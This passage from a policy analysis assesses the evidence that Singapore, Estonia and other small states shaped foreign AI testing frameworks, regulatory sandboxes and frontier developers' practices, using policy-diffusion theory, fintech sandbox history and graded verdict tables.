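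Singapore presented the Consensus to a ministerial roundtable at its own technology summit, and IMDA's release, *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (PR Newswire, 2025), described the country as "influencing global norms for AI". Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, also raised the Consensus at a United Nations panel, where she called for standard evaluation methods that work under different countries' rules (*Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). Ministers and diplomats therefore heard about the document, but these events are not evidence that anyone acted on it.

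A second exchange followed in May 2026, in the same week as that year's summit. The AI Verify Foundation lists four announcements from that week: the accreditation programme, the updated framework for agents, a case study on the responsible use of an agent called OpenClaw, and a discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents. All four are Singaporean, and the list includes no new set of shared research priorities.

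As far as an outsider can see, the later documents on testing owe little to the Consensus. The ISO proposal cites the network's joint tests and a Japanese guide but not the Consensus, which had appeared only weeks before the vote closed. UK AISI's account of the network's 2026 guidance mainly credits NIST. A fairer test of the Consensus's influence would be whether funders and laboratories chose different projects because of it, since it was never meant to be a testing manual. Singapore could ask the conference's participants what work they have started since, and whether they would have done it anyway.

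## Setting the standard of proof for influence

A government that publishes an AI testing guide a year after Singapore may have copied Singapore, or may already have been planning one. Political scientists have studied this problem with other policies for decades. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that policy diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided independently. Anyone who claims influence therefore needs evidence against independence, and a list of similar policies is rarely enough.

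### Four ways a policy spreads

Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found evidence of all four in the anti-smoking rules of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Each leaves different traces:

- **Learning:** a government adopts a policy because it worked elsewhere. Adoption should follow good results, and officials should be able to name them.
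- **Competition:** a government adopts a policy to avoid losing investment or trade to a rival. The policy should spread first among countries that compete for the same companies.
- **Imitation:** a government wants to resemble the one that has the policy, whatever the results. It may adopt the policy before there are any results, or where there is little use for it.
- **Coercion:** a more powerful government or organisation imposes the policy, for instance as a condition of a loan. An evaluator should be able to identify the powerful body, show that it wanted the policy and explain how it applied pressure.

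Learning and imitation can look alike to an outside observer. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot stove after watching someone get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

A small state can't coerce a large one, and small states usually imitate larger ones rather than the reverse. Shipan and Volden tested whether American cities copied their nearest larger neighbour, and found that smaller cities relied more on imitation while larger ones were better at learning. Imitation also had a shorter-lived effect than the other mechanisms. If countries behave like these cities, a small state that wants to influence a large one should rely mostly on the large state learning from its experience, which requires published results. Singapore's case studies leave out the test scores, so they show foreign officials how to run a test but not how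 much good it did.

Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, consider the usual four mechanisms of policy diffusion a patchy set, and real cases often mix them. The EU's AI sandboxes are hard to classify. The AI Act requires every member state to have one, which is closest to coercion, but the member states helped to pass the Act. Because of this requirement, sandboxes in all 27 states would not be evidence that the other 26 governments set theirs up because they admired Spain's.

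### Two copies of the same original

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper comparing the marriage customs of different peoples. He objected that some of them might have copied their customs from a common source, in which case those customs would not be independent examples. Researchers still call this Galton's problem (Gilardi 2012, *Transnational diffusion*).

In AI governance, the most likely common source is the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. They cover transparency, robustness and accountability, so two governments that started from them will use those words even if neither has read the other's work. AI Verify's principle on "inclusive growth" closely resembles an OECD heading, so a foreign framework with the same phrase probably took it from the OECD.

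Governments may also react to the same event. Many began work on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the order in which they finished may only reflect how quickly each drafts documents.

The best way around both problems is to look for details that the common source lacks, especially mistakes. Gilardi describes how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens, including references to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela was on the Mexican list, so it blacklisted itself. Singapore has accidentally created a similar marker by publishing a mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting very rare failures. A foreign guide that repeated this figure for the same failure rate and confidence level would almost certainly have taken it from Singapore's documents or from whoever wrote the article where it first appeared.

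### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. In each case, government B is supposed to have followed government A.

| Evidence | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Later in time | B publishes a testing guide a year after A | Both reacted to the same event |
| 2. Similar wording | The two guides list the same principles | Both used the OECD's |
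| 3. Official contact | Officials met before B wrote its guide | They discussed something else, or B had already decided |
| 4. Explicit citation | B's guide names A's | B was being polite, or wanted support for a decision it had already made |
| 5. Reuse of the tool itself | B's staff run A's software | A few engineers found it handy, and policy stayed the same |
| 6. A changed decision | B had chosen another method and switched because of A's results | B's records leave out other reasons for the switch |

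The ranking is a guide, and a strong example of a lower-ranked kind of evidence can be more convincing than a weak example of a higher-ranked kind. For instance, a copied mistake counts only as similar wording, but it is better evidence of influence than a footnote added out of courtesy.

Only the sixth kind directly addresses whether B would have acted differently without A. The most useful documents are an early draft without the disputed requirement, a later draft with it, and a memo explaining the change. Interviews also help, preferably with people who gain nothing by crediting A. Researchers call this method process tracing.

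The main alternative is to test statistically, across many countries and years, whether the policies of a country's neighbours, trading partners or competitors predict its own after allowing for domestic conditions. AI testing schemes are too few and too recent for this to work well, so an evaluator will have to rely mainly on documents and interviews.

### An example with odds

This invented example shows how much each kind of evidence should change an evaluator's mind about whether B copied A. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it did, a probability of 20%. She then estimates how much likelier a piece of evidence would be if B had copied A than if it had not, and multiplies the odds by that ratio. Each row of the table starts from the original odds of 1 to 4.

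| What she finds | Chance if B copied | Chance if B did not | Ratio | New odds | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| An explicit citation | 50% | 2% | 25 | 25 to 4 | 86% |
| No citation | 50% | 98% | 0.51 | 0.51 to 4 | 11% |

Similar wording is weak evidence that A's guide influenced another, because if 50 governments each wrote a guide without looking at A's, about 30 would still use similar wording. An evaluator who searches worldwide will therefore find many matches even if A had no influence, so she should decide which countries and features to compare before she starts.

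A citation is much better evidence than a resemblance, because governments that did not copy a guide seldom have a reason to cite it. If she finds both, multiplying 1.5 by 25 would overstate the evidence. A guide that cites another will usually resemble it too, so the resemblance adds little.

How much a missing citation counts against copying depends on local citation habits. If 10% of governments that copied a source cited it, and 0.4% of those that didn't copy it cited it, a citation would be 25 times as likely from a government that copied. But a missing citation would lower the probability of copying only from 20% to 18%.

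The starting probability also matters. If the evaluator began at 5% because B had a long record of developing its own rules, the same citation would raise the probability to only 57%, rather than 86%. All these figures are probabilities that B copied A's text. They don't measure whether A changed B's decision, because B might have decided to regulate for its own reasons and then copied the text.

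### How financial sandboxes spread

Sandboxes for financial technology, or fintech, have a longer record than AI testing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first in November 2015 and admitted its first group of firms in November 2016. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive Fintech* (2019), a report from a UN advocate's office (UNSGSA) and a Cambridge research centre (CCAF), traces the idea to demand that the FCA had seen at its innovation office, which answers companies' questions about the rules.

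Singapore and Hong Kong also opened their first sandboxes in 2016, according to a table by CEI (2022), an American think tank, and Abu Dhabi's financial centre followed at about the same time. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covered 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, and 70% of them were in emerging and developing economies. The idea later spread to AI, and EPRS traces the AI Act's sandboxes to the British one.

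The evidence that Britain influenced the others is fairly strong. Ivo Jenik, a specialist in financial regulation, said in CBPN's *In Conversation with Ivo Jenik* (2019) that two years earlier most sandboxes had used the FCA's blueprint, though they applied it in different ways. This is one expert's account rather than a set of official citations, but it describes reuse of a specific design, which independent invention would not easily explain.

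Early adopters could learn from Britain how to design a sandbox, but the dates show that they had little evidence that it worked. Singapore's sandbox opened before the first British firms could have finished their six-month tests. The first study of whether the British sandbox helped firms raise money appeared in November 2020, by which time around 50 countries had a sandbox.

### Why governments adopted them

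In a 2019 survey of 31 regulators in 28 countries, nearly 85% said they had set up a sandbox or similar scheme to keep up with the market and learn about new products, according to CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*. That is a sensible reason, but it does not explain why so many chose a sandbox, because an innovation hub also lets regulators learn about new products and reaches many more firms. Innovation hubs in the survey accepted 170 applications on average, while sandboxes averaged 13, according to CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion*.

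Part of the attraction was probably publicity. *Innovative Regulatory Approaches* (2024), from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI), observes that a sandbox seems to be a clearer signal to the market than other schemes that a country welcomes new firms. That would suit a government competing for start-ups, but also one that only wanted to look modern.

The World Bank found that some regulators had opened sandboxes where there was almost no fintech activity. Few firms applied and even fewer entered, so the costs may have exceeded the benefits. Britain created its sandbox after companies asked for help, and these regulators copied it without having the same demand.

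The Baltic countries considered the same model and chose differently. Lithuania adopted a fintech sandbox in 2018 and Latvia in 2021, while Estonia did not adopt one. *To sandbox or not to sandbox* (Raudla, Juuse and colleagues, 2025) attributes these decisions mainly to individuals who pushed for the idea, diffusion from abroad, and officials' beliefs about their legal limits and capacity. This is stronger evidence of influence than a count of countries because it examines how governments decided.

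*Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) found that only 11 of 30 countries in the European Economic Area ran a fintech sandbox. No condition in the analysis came close to being necessary or sufficient for having one, and six of the 11 adopters had the same measured profile as countries without one. Foreign influence could explain some of this, but so could an energetic official who doesn't appear in any dataset.

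Estonia's choice may well have been sensible. Its financial regulator already put innovators in touch with specialists who could explain the law. UNSGSA concluded that sandboxes are neither necessary nor sufficient for financial inclusion, and that innovation offices and other tools can achieve similar results. A government can learn from a foreign experiment and decide not to repeat it, and counting adopters misses this kind of influence.

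### What the British sandbox did for firms

The best evidence of sandbox results concerns firms' funding. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied the 118 firms that the FCA admitted in five groups, using funding data from 2014 to mid-2019. They first compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. They then compared participants with firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender.

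Both comparisons produced almost the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and was no longer statistically significant four quarters after entry. Small and young firms benefited most, and participants attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission works partly as a stamp of approval and partly by reducing the cost and uncertainty of regulation.

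The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that participants were more likely to survive and to file patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found benefits for the wider industry as well.

The FCA chose promising firms, which could bias the results. Comparing early and late entrants removes much of this bias, since the FCA picked both groups and their funding had not followed different trends before entry. Matching is weaker because investors can see qualities that the data do not include. The 15% figure is believable for Britain, but it does not measure safety. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability.

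The British result may not apply to a small state either. British fintech start-ups raised around 18% of global fintech start-up funding over the previous decade, so they had many investors nearby. Accelerate Estonia's forecasts use the same 15% and 50% figures, probably taken from the British study. If so, the forecasts are not separate evidence that sandboxes work in Estonia.

### Originators and fast followers

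Britain, which started the first fintech sandbox, is not a small state. Singapore and Abu Dhabi followed quickly, which let them borrow a design and look welcoming to start-ups before most of their rivals did.

A follower will find it much harder to show that it influenced anyone else. The UAE's central bank issued its *Sandbox Conditions Regulation* in 2023, seven years after the British sandbox began. The regulation exempts participants from licensing for a limited time, assigns each a case supervisor and sets out how they leave the sandbox. British participants also have a case officer and a fixed test period. But by 2023 the central bank could have found these features in Abu Dhabi, in Singapore or in the World Bank's guide, so the resemblance does not show where they came from.

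Countries with small markets sometimes originate policies that spread. Chile, then a country of about 11 million people, pioneered pension privatisation in the 1980s, and other Latin American governments followed. Gilardi cites research by Kurt Weyland, who argues that a complete model like Chile's is more likely to spread without major changes than a general principle, such as efficiency in health care. Weyland also found that World Bank pressure could not account for the wave of pension reforms. Chile's case shows that a country can set an example without much economic power, though the model's spread is not evidence that it was good for pensioners.

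For AI testing, this favours a complete procedure over another list of principles, because a government can adopt a procedure more or less whole and an evaluator can trace it more easily. The fintech record also suggests that fast followers could have influence. Dozens of governments chose sandboxes before anyone had properly measured the results, so a small state that published a good evaluation in 2018 might have influenced more of them than one that merely opened a sandbox early. AI testing is at a similar stage now, which is another reason to run the randomised trial described earlier.

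### Why a small state cannot copy Brussels

The EU can influence companies worldwide without persuading other governments. Companies follow its rules everywhere because they want to sell in Europe and find it cheaper to run one version of a product than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The "California effect" is an older American example. California tightened its limits on car emissions in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and carmakers complied rather than lose the market. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule may then ask their home governments to adopt it, so that their competitors have to pay too.

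Market size affects how a company responds to a new rule. In an invented example, a safety requirement would cost an AI company $10 million a year if it changed its product everywhere, or $15 million if it maintained a separate version for one market. The company earns $300 million a year in a large market and $5 million in a small one. It will change the product everywhere if the large market imposes the requirement, but it would lose less by leaving the small market than by complying there.

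If a separate version costs only $2 million, the company will stay in both markets but make a local version for whichever one imposes the requirement, and its customers elsewhere will see no change. The Brussels effect therefore requires both a large market and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions.

The broker role Tran describes does not require a large market. But a broker has influence through other people's decisions, so the small state still has to show that those decisions changed.

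A small state can also try to spread its methods through demand from larger markets. Gilardi describes a study of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Companies adopted it more in countries that traded heavily with places where the certificate was already common, while a country's general dependence on exports made no difference. If Singapore's methods enter an ISO standard and European or American buyers ask for it, companies may follow those methods to keep these customers. An evaluator would then have to separate Singapore's contribution to the standard from the buyers' pressure to adopt it, and could credit Singapore only with the parts it had demonstrably contributed.

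## Tracing whether other governments adopted the tools

The foreign document that most closely matches Singapore's frameworks is a regional guide that Singapore led the drafting of. The clearest reuse of Singapore's software is by developers at a Dutch ministry. Neither case shows that a foreign government changed a decision because of Singapore's work, which would be the strongest evidence of influence. The evidence in most other cases is limited to timing, similarity or meetings, and in several of them the larger country had the idea first.

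### South-East Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, launched its voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide covers traditional AI, and a supplement on generative AI followed in January 2025. Both resemble earlier documents from Singapore.

| Feature | Singapore | ASEAN | Could both have used another source? |
|---|---|---|---|
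| Structure of the advice on traditional AI | Four headings (2020) | The same four headings | Unlikely |
| Degrees of human oversight | A person is in, over or out of "the loop" | The same three | Unlikely, given the wording |
| General principles | Transparency, fairness, security and others | Seven, including these | Yes, the OECD, UNESCO or the EU |
| Structure of the advice on generative AI | Nine "dimensions" (May 2024) | Nine recommendations | Unlikely |

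The guide's four headings are internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. They appear in the same order, and almost word for word, in the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. The law firm Linklaters also found the guide to be in line with the Singaporean framework in its comparison, *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*.

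The ASEAN guide's wording on human oversight is even stronger evidence that it drew on Singapore's work. The guide uses Singapore's term "human-over-the-loop", which means that a person supervises the system and can step in. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which ASEAN lists among the texts its drafters consulted, express a similar idea as "human-on-the-loop".

The guide's acknowledgements are less helpful. ASEAN names Singapore's framework and the OECD's principles as examples of what governments and international bodies had already published, but when it describes the drafting, it names only the UNESCO and EU texts as examples of what the drafters had referred to. Someone who relied on that description would miss the most obvious source, Singapore's framework. But Singapore is prominent elsewhere in the guide. Two of the six case studies come from its government, and BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN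 Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* noted references to the AI Verify Foundation and to a Singaporean certificate in AI ethics.

The supplement, ASEAN's *Expanded Guide* (2025), follows the same pattern. Its nine recommendations are "generally similar" to the nine dimensions of IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note from another law firm. Incident reporting comes fourth and testing fifth in both documents. Project Moonshot is one of the supplement's four case studies, alongside a Vietnamese language model, a Thai one and the consulting company Accenture's internal programme.

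According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the Singaporean agency led development of the original guide and chairs the working group that wrote the supplement. The matching passages therefore show that Singapore wrote much of the regional text, or at least supplied the model for it. Persuading nine other governments to endorse that text is a diplomatic achievement for a country of about six million people, but those governments did not independently choose Singapore's framework over the alternatives.

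Allen and colleagues correctly cite the ASEAN guide as a visible case of Singapore's influence, but Singapore's influence on the document does not establish that the guide affected national policy. The US-ASEAN Business Council pointed out in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* that, because the guide is voluntary, its effectiveness would depend on how closely members referred to it in their own strategies.

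Other governments did not necessarily adopt the tools. Vietnam belongs to ASEAN, but it has since passed a binding AI law, so it did not follow Singapore on the largest question, whether to have such a law at all. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) groups Vietnam's law with the EU's AI Act because both regulate AI much like a product that might be unsafe. Vietnamese officials may still use the guide where the law leaves them a choice.

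### The playbook for small states

Singapore also reaches small countries outside its region through the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries that it helped establish at the United Nations in 1992. After some members asked for examples of how other governments handle AI, Singapore and Rwanda responded with IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). The playbook covers skills and infrastructure, the development and use of AI, trust, and international partnerships, and only a small part of it concerns testing.

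In the playbook, IMDA thanks 24 countries, including Estonia, Malta and Denmark, for their feedback, contributions or support. Several supplied comments for the opening pages. Fiji's ambassador in Geneva called the playbook a valuable guide, and Papua New Guinea wrote that it would first use AI for land management. Estonia's economy ministry urged small states to make what they create open-source and reusable across borders.

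These comments could not be evidence that governments used the playbook, because IMDA printed them in it. They show that officials were in contact and liked the project. Rwanda's role in compiling the examples does not show adoption either, since the country already had a national AI policy by then.

A country could also use the playbook without following Singapore. The playbook's examples include Estonia's programme of university courses and training for public servants, and a government that copied it would be adopting an Estonian idea it had learned about through Singapore. A later national strategy that cites the playbook would be evidence of use, as would an official who can name a programme that came from it. IMDA intends to update the playbook periodically, so before the next edition it could ask all 108 members which parts they used and which they tried and dropped.

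### Where the EU's sandbox article came from

The European Commission included sandboxes in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. AI Verify appeared in 2022 and Singapore's assurance sandbox in 2025, so neither can have inspired the proposal. Any influence Singapore had at that stage must have come through its older fintech sandbox or its 2019 framework.

The Commission drew on European sources to explain its choice, including Council conclusions that EU governments approved in November 2020 and a 2018 report on fintech sandboxes by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. The conclusions gave member states a common definition of a sandbox. The Commission borrowed from financial regulators the idea that a sandbox can use existing legal flexibility without suspending any rules. At least 12 member states had also supported sandboxes in their national strategies, so the Commission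 did not need a foreign country to suggest the idea.

Britain, where fintech sandboxes began, is still the most likely original source. EPRS notes that Britain and Norway had also set up sandboxes for AI products before the AI Act passed.

Norway is the more interesting precedent because it is a small state, with about 5.6 million people. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, launched a sandbox for responsible AI in 2020. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reported in *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021) that the scheme followed the framework of a larger country's regulator, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had just completed a pilot.

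Data protection sandboxes in Norway and elsewhere consist mainly of dialogue with the regulator and do not exempt companies from the law. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. But Britain's ICO ran its pilot before Norway did, so we cannot tell from the similarity which of the two schemes the Commission had in mind, if either.

Both regulators also commented on the proposal, Datatilsynet (2021) to the Norwegian government in June and ICO (2021) in July. The Commission had already included sandboxes by then, so these comments could have affected only the later wording.

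The evidence for Singapore is weaker. ForHumanity's *Europe's AI Sandboxes* (2024) presents the British and Singaporean fintech sandboxes as early successes, but it is an outside account written three years after the proposal. Officials were certainly in contact. The OECD thanks a Commission official and three people from IMDA in the acknowledgements of *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They may have exchanged useful ideas, but also too late to explain the proposal.

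Singapore's work may also be linked to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The Commission started from 132 uses of AI in a draft of ISO/IEC TR 24030, the technical report to which Singapore has contributed examples. If the draft already included those examples, the Commission would have considered some Singaporean material. But it then applied its own risk criteria, so this would not mean that Singapore had shaped the list.

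### What small EU members contributed

Small EU members had a different opportunity because the Council presidency rotates among all member states. During Malta's presidency in 2017, member states compiled their practices for making laws that leave room for innovation, but only a few reported any experiments. Slovenia used the Maltese document as its starting point four years later, according to the Council of the European Union's *State of play on the use of regulatory sandboxes* (2021).

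Slovenia used a questionnaire to ask every member state about its sandboxes, including whether the experience had changed a regulation, had changed nothing, or was too recent to judge. The Slovenian presidency planned to discuss the first findings in September 2021 and hold a workshop in October. This work was useful, but it came after the Commission's proposal, and collecting other countries' experience is not the same as persuading them to adopt a design of one's own.

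Small member states may have had more influence during the negotiations that followed. The Commission had proposed allowing authorities to set up AI sandboxes, but the final Act requires every member state to have or share one. If Estonia or Malta argued for this change, the evidence should be in the successive drafts and the governments' written comments on them.

Germany provides a clearer example of a large country that set out to learn from a smaller one. *Regulatory sandboxes*, from the German economics ministry (BMWK), describes an expert report on sandbox laws around the world, which examined France, Denmark and Japan in detail to find approaches that could improve German law. The report shows that Germany seriously considered the approach of Denmark, a country of about six million people, but proving adoption would require a German provision that came from Denmark. Germany also held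 the Council presidency when the 2020 conclusions passed, so lessons from Denmark could in theory have spread beyond Germany.

The influence of small EU member states should now be easier to trace. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 57 of the AI Act requires sandbox reports to include lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. If Estonia reported that a documentation rule had confused ten companies, and the Commission then amended the rule and cited the Estonian trial, that would be the strongest kind of evidence of Estonia's influence.

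### The September 2026 proposal

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on sandboxes in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. Governments agreed on it in December. Estonia had presented its plan for legal exemptions in May, and the Recommendation also accepts temporary exemptions, so Estonia might have influenced it.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026), places the wider package under a 2025 EU strategy for start-ups, which came a year before the Estonian presentation. The Council's 2020 conclusions had also already covered "experimentation clauses", which let authorities apply the law flexibly during a trial. Estonia and the Commission could both have started from the strategy and the conclusions.

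The details of the Recommendation do not suggest Estonian influence either. Under it, governments should set conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidentiality and how a product leaves the sandbox, The Brussels Times reported. They should also have a procedure for stopping harmful experiments. Almost any careful sandbox law would cover these points. Estonia's three-layer plan is more distinctive, so a European text with the same layers would be much stronger evidence of influence.

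The Commission says the proposal builds on lessons from member states and existing EU initiatives, but it credits no particular country in its press release. Divissenko sees the proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which would give national experiments more weight. If so, Estonia's best chance of influence is still ahead. The Recommendation encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, and a country with a few honestly reported trials could contribute much to it.

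James Lawless, Ireland's minister for research and innovation, spoke for the measure when governments agreed on it. Ireland, which has about 5.5 million people, chaired the Council at the time. A small state therefore helped bring about the agreement, but through the EU's rotating presidency rather than by running a good testbed.

### Britain, the United States, Japan and India

Britain's fintech and data protection sandboxes are older than AI Verify, so neither can have come from it. The joint tests that the British and Singaporean institutes led are good evidence of cooperation. If the British institute replaced one of its own methods with a Singaporean one and explained why, that would be evidence of adoption.

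The main sandbox plans in the United States differ in kind from Singapore's. Texas has approved a sandbox, and legislators in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania have proposed them. IAPP's overview of AI sandboxes classifies all three as regulatory, but lists Singapore's as an "innovation sandbox" that gives companies material support. Andrews compared a US Senate bill with Singapore's programme as an outside commentator, so the comparison is not evidence that the bill's sponsors had Singapore in mind.

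The fintech record also shows that Americans can know about a foreign scheme without adopting it. Nabil, in an American law journal, describes the sandboxes of Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as well known but finds limited federal interest in such programmes. The US consumer finance regulator opened two narrow sandboxes in September 2019 and let one expire three years later. The history of the crosswalks suggests that most of the visible influence on AI testing has run from the United States to Singapore.

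Japan's sandbox for all sectors dates from 2018, too early to have been copied from Singapore's AI programme. Japan could have learned from Singapore's 2016 fintech sandbox, but also from Britain's or several others. In AI testing, the joint tests and the ISO proposal's use of a Japanese guide suggest that the two countries work roughly as equals.

It is still unclear whether India borrowed from Singapore, Estonia or the UAE. To find out, an evaluator would have to check the Indian government's plans for sandboxes and AI assurance, including earlier drafts, for features specific to those countries. Singapore's appearance in a list of foreign examples would not be enough, because officials often include such lists to reassure readers that a plan is normal, and the same list may name five countries with incompatible schemes. It would be stronger evidence if the Indian authorities had adopted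 Singapore's checks or paid for a similar service to match companies with testers.

### Foreign use of the software and the newer rules

Software is easier to trace than policy because developers have to name the package they install. The best example is still the Dutch interior ministry's work with AI Verify's technical tests. The ministry, in a country with three times Singapore's population, reused the tool itself, and there is no sign that Singapore pressured it to do so.

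The Dutch case remains modest because it concerns software rather than policy, and many other libraries can calculate the same fairness measures. It would be useful to find out whether any Dutch agency has corrected or withdrawn an algorithm after one of these tests and, if so, whether the ministry's existing tools would have found the fault anyway.

The NAAIMES guidance cites both Moonshot and the Starter Kit, which is a different kind of evidence for adoption. But Singapore is one of the network's ten members, so the citations come partly from Singapore itself. Routine use of Moonshot at another member's institute, outside a joint exercise, would be stronger evidence.

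Singapore's framework for AI agents is less than a year old, so other governments have had little time to copy it. When similar rules do appear, they may instead come from joint tests of agents that members of the international network ran in July 2025, six months before Singapore published its framework. For example, if Canada and Singapore both tell companies to record an agent's actions, both may have learned this from the tests.

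It is also too early to look for copies of Estonia's agent code, because no foreign government has yet had a working register to study. Later, a limit of one agent per person and a shared register linking each agent to its owner would suggest copying. A general plan to give AI agents digital identities would be weak evidence of copying, because many governments could arrive at that without Estonia.

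The influence of the UAE's RegLab and test lab is also difficult to trace because there is little published detail to copy. A foreign regulator might admire either scheme and still be unable to reproduce it. Temporary licences for new technologies resemble sandboxes in many countries, so a similar law abroad would not by itself show that the UAE had influenced it.

### The case for wider influence

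People who believe that Singapore has wide influence could reply that this search is too narrow, because officials rarely cite the courses where they learned a subject. A civil servant in Cambodia who has to write AI guidance may start with the ASEAN guide, ask a Singaporean colleague for advice and borrow categories that now seem obvious. Singapore would then have shaped the guidance even if the text never mentioned it.

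This is a serious argument, especially for South-East Asia. Singapore chairs the regional working group, which also shares information and runs workshops. According to IMDA, the group ran a course for AI policy leaders in Singapore in September 2025 with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Smaller governments with no AI specialists have good reason to use what the group offers. Where officials seldom cite their sources, a missing citation is very weak evidence that a government didn't adopt the tools, as the earlier example with odds showed.

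But Google helped to run the course, and Microsoft was involved in a seminar three months earlier. An official who came home in favour of voluntary rules might therefore have been persuaded by Singapore, by the companies, or by neither. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of Singapore's influence unless the words are specific to Singapore.

Researchers could still test the argument by searching national guidelines from before and after 2024 for the four headings and for "human-over-the-loop". They would need a comparison group of similar countries outside ASEAN, because Singapore's framework was available to everyone and governments everywhere were writing more about AI. In an invented example, the number of governments with these features rises from two to six among nine ASEAN countries, and from one to three among nine comparable countries elsewhere. The guide and the training might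 then account for about two of the four additional ASEAN governments. With so few countries, that difference could easily be chance, so researchers would also need interviews to establish whether the guide and the training had influenced these governments.

The training would be simpler to evaluate. If a course had more qualified applicants than places, the organisers could choose participants by lottery. A year later, they could compare the officials who got places with those who didn't, for example by checking whether their ministries had required a test before buying an AI system. Those who missed out could take the next course, so the trial would only delay their training.

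### Verdicts

The ratings below concern evidence of influence, and a low rating does not mean that a tool is bad.

| Instrument | Possible adopter | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Model Framework (2020) | ASEAN, in its 2024 guide | Same four headings and oversight terms; Singapore led the drafting | Strong for the text, unproven for national policies |
| Singapore's generative AI framework (2024) | ASEAN, in its 2025 supplement | Nine similar recommendations; IMDA chaired the group | Strong for the text, unproven for national policies |
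| AI Playbook for Small States | Members of the Forum of Small States | IMDA thanks 24 countries | Contact only |
| AI Verify's technical tests | Dutch interior ministry | Developers documented their reuse of the code | Strong for reuse, unproven for policy |
| Moonshot and the Starter Kit | NAAIMES | Explicit recommendation, by a network that includes Singapore | Moderate |
| Singapore's fintech sandbox | EU, in the AI Act | Later accounts name it beside Britain's | Weak |
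| Norway's AI sandbox | EU, in the AI Act | Earlier date and similar design, but Britain came first | Weak to moderate |
| Danish approach to legal experiments | Germany | The government had experts study what it could transfer | Moderate for learning, unproven for adoption |
| Estonia's exemption plan | EU, in the 2026 Recommendation | Earlier date; both allow exemptions | Weak |
| Singapore's AI testing programmes | Britain | Joint tests with both countries' tools | Strong for cooperation, unproven for adoption |
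| Singapore's assurance sandbox | US states and Congress | An outside commentator's comparison; the American schemes differ in kind | Very weak |
| Singapore's AI testing programmes | Japan | Joint tests; Japan's own sandbox is older | Strong for cooperation, unproven for adoption |
| Any of the three countries' schemes | India | Not established | No verdict |
| Singapore's agent framework and Estonia's agent code | None established | Both date from 2026 | Too early |
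| The UAE's RegLab and test lab | None established | Little published detail to trace | No verdict |

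## Checking whether frontier developers changed their practices

A frontier developer can join a small state's foundation, sign an agreement with its government and take part in its trials without changing how it trains or releases its models. Most of the cases come from Singapore because it has dealings with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but few of those dealings involve testing a frontier model.

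### Six levels of engagement

| Level | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Membership | Joins a body such as the AI Verify Foundation | Google and Microsoft |
| 2. Comments | Responds to a draft | Company feedback on Singapore's starter kits |
| 3. Joint work | Contributes staff or technology to a trial, or helps develop tests | Google's agents sandbox; Microsoft's and Anthropic's promises to Singapore |
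| 4. Released models | Has a model on the market that outsiders can test | Singapore's red teaming challenge; Estonia's language leaderboard |
| 5. Pre-release access | Gives outsiders a model before its launch | Leading developers and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| 6. A changed decision | Retrains, repairs, delays or restricts a model because of an outsider | OpenAI's repairs after American tests; the US block on releasing Anthropic models to foreigners |

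A company doesn't have to go through these levels in order. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama without asking its developer, Meta, and if they publish a fault they find in it, Meta could still correct it.

In one of the two examples at level six, OpenAI made its repairs after a technical finding, which is a kind of influence a testbed might have. In the other, the American government used its power over an American company, and Singapore has no such power.

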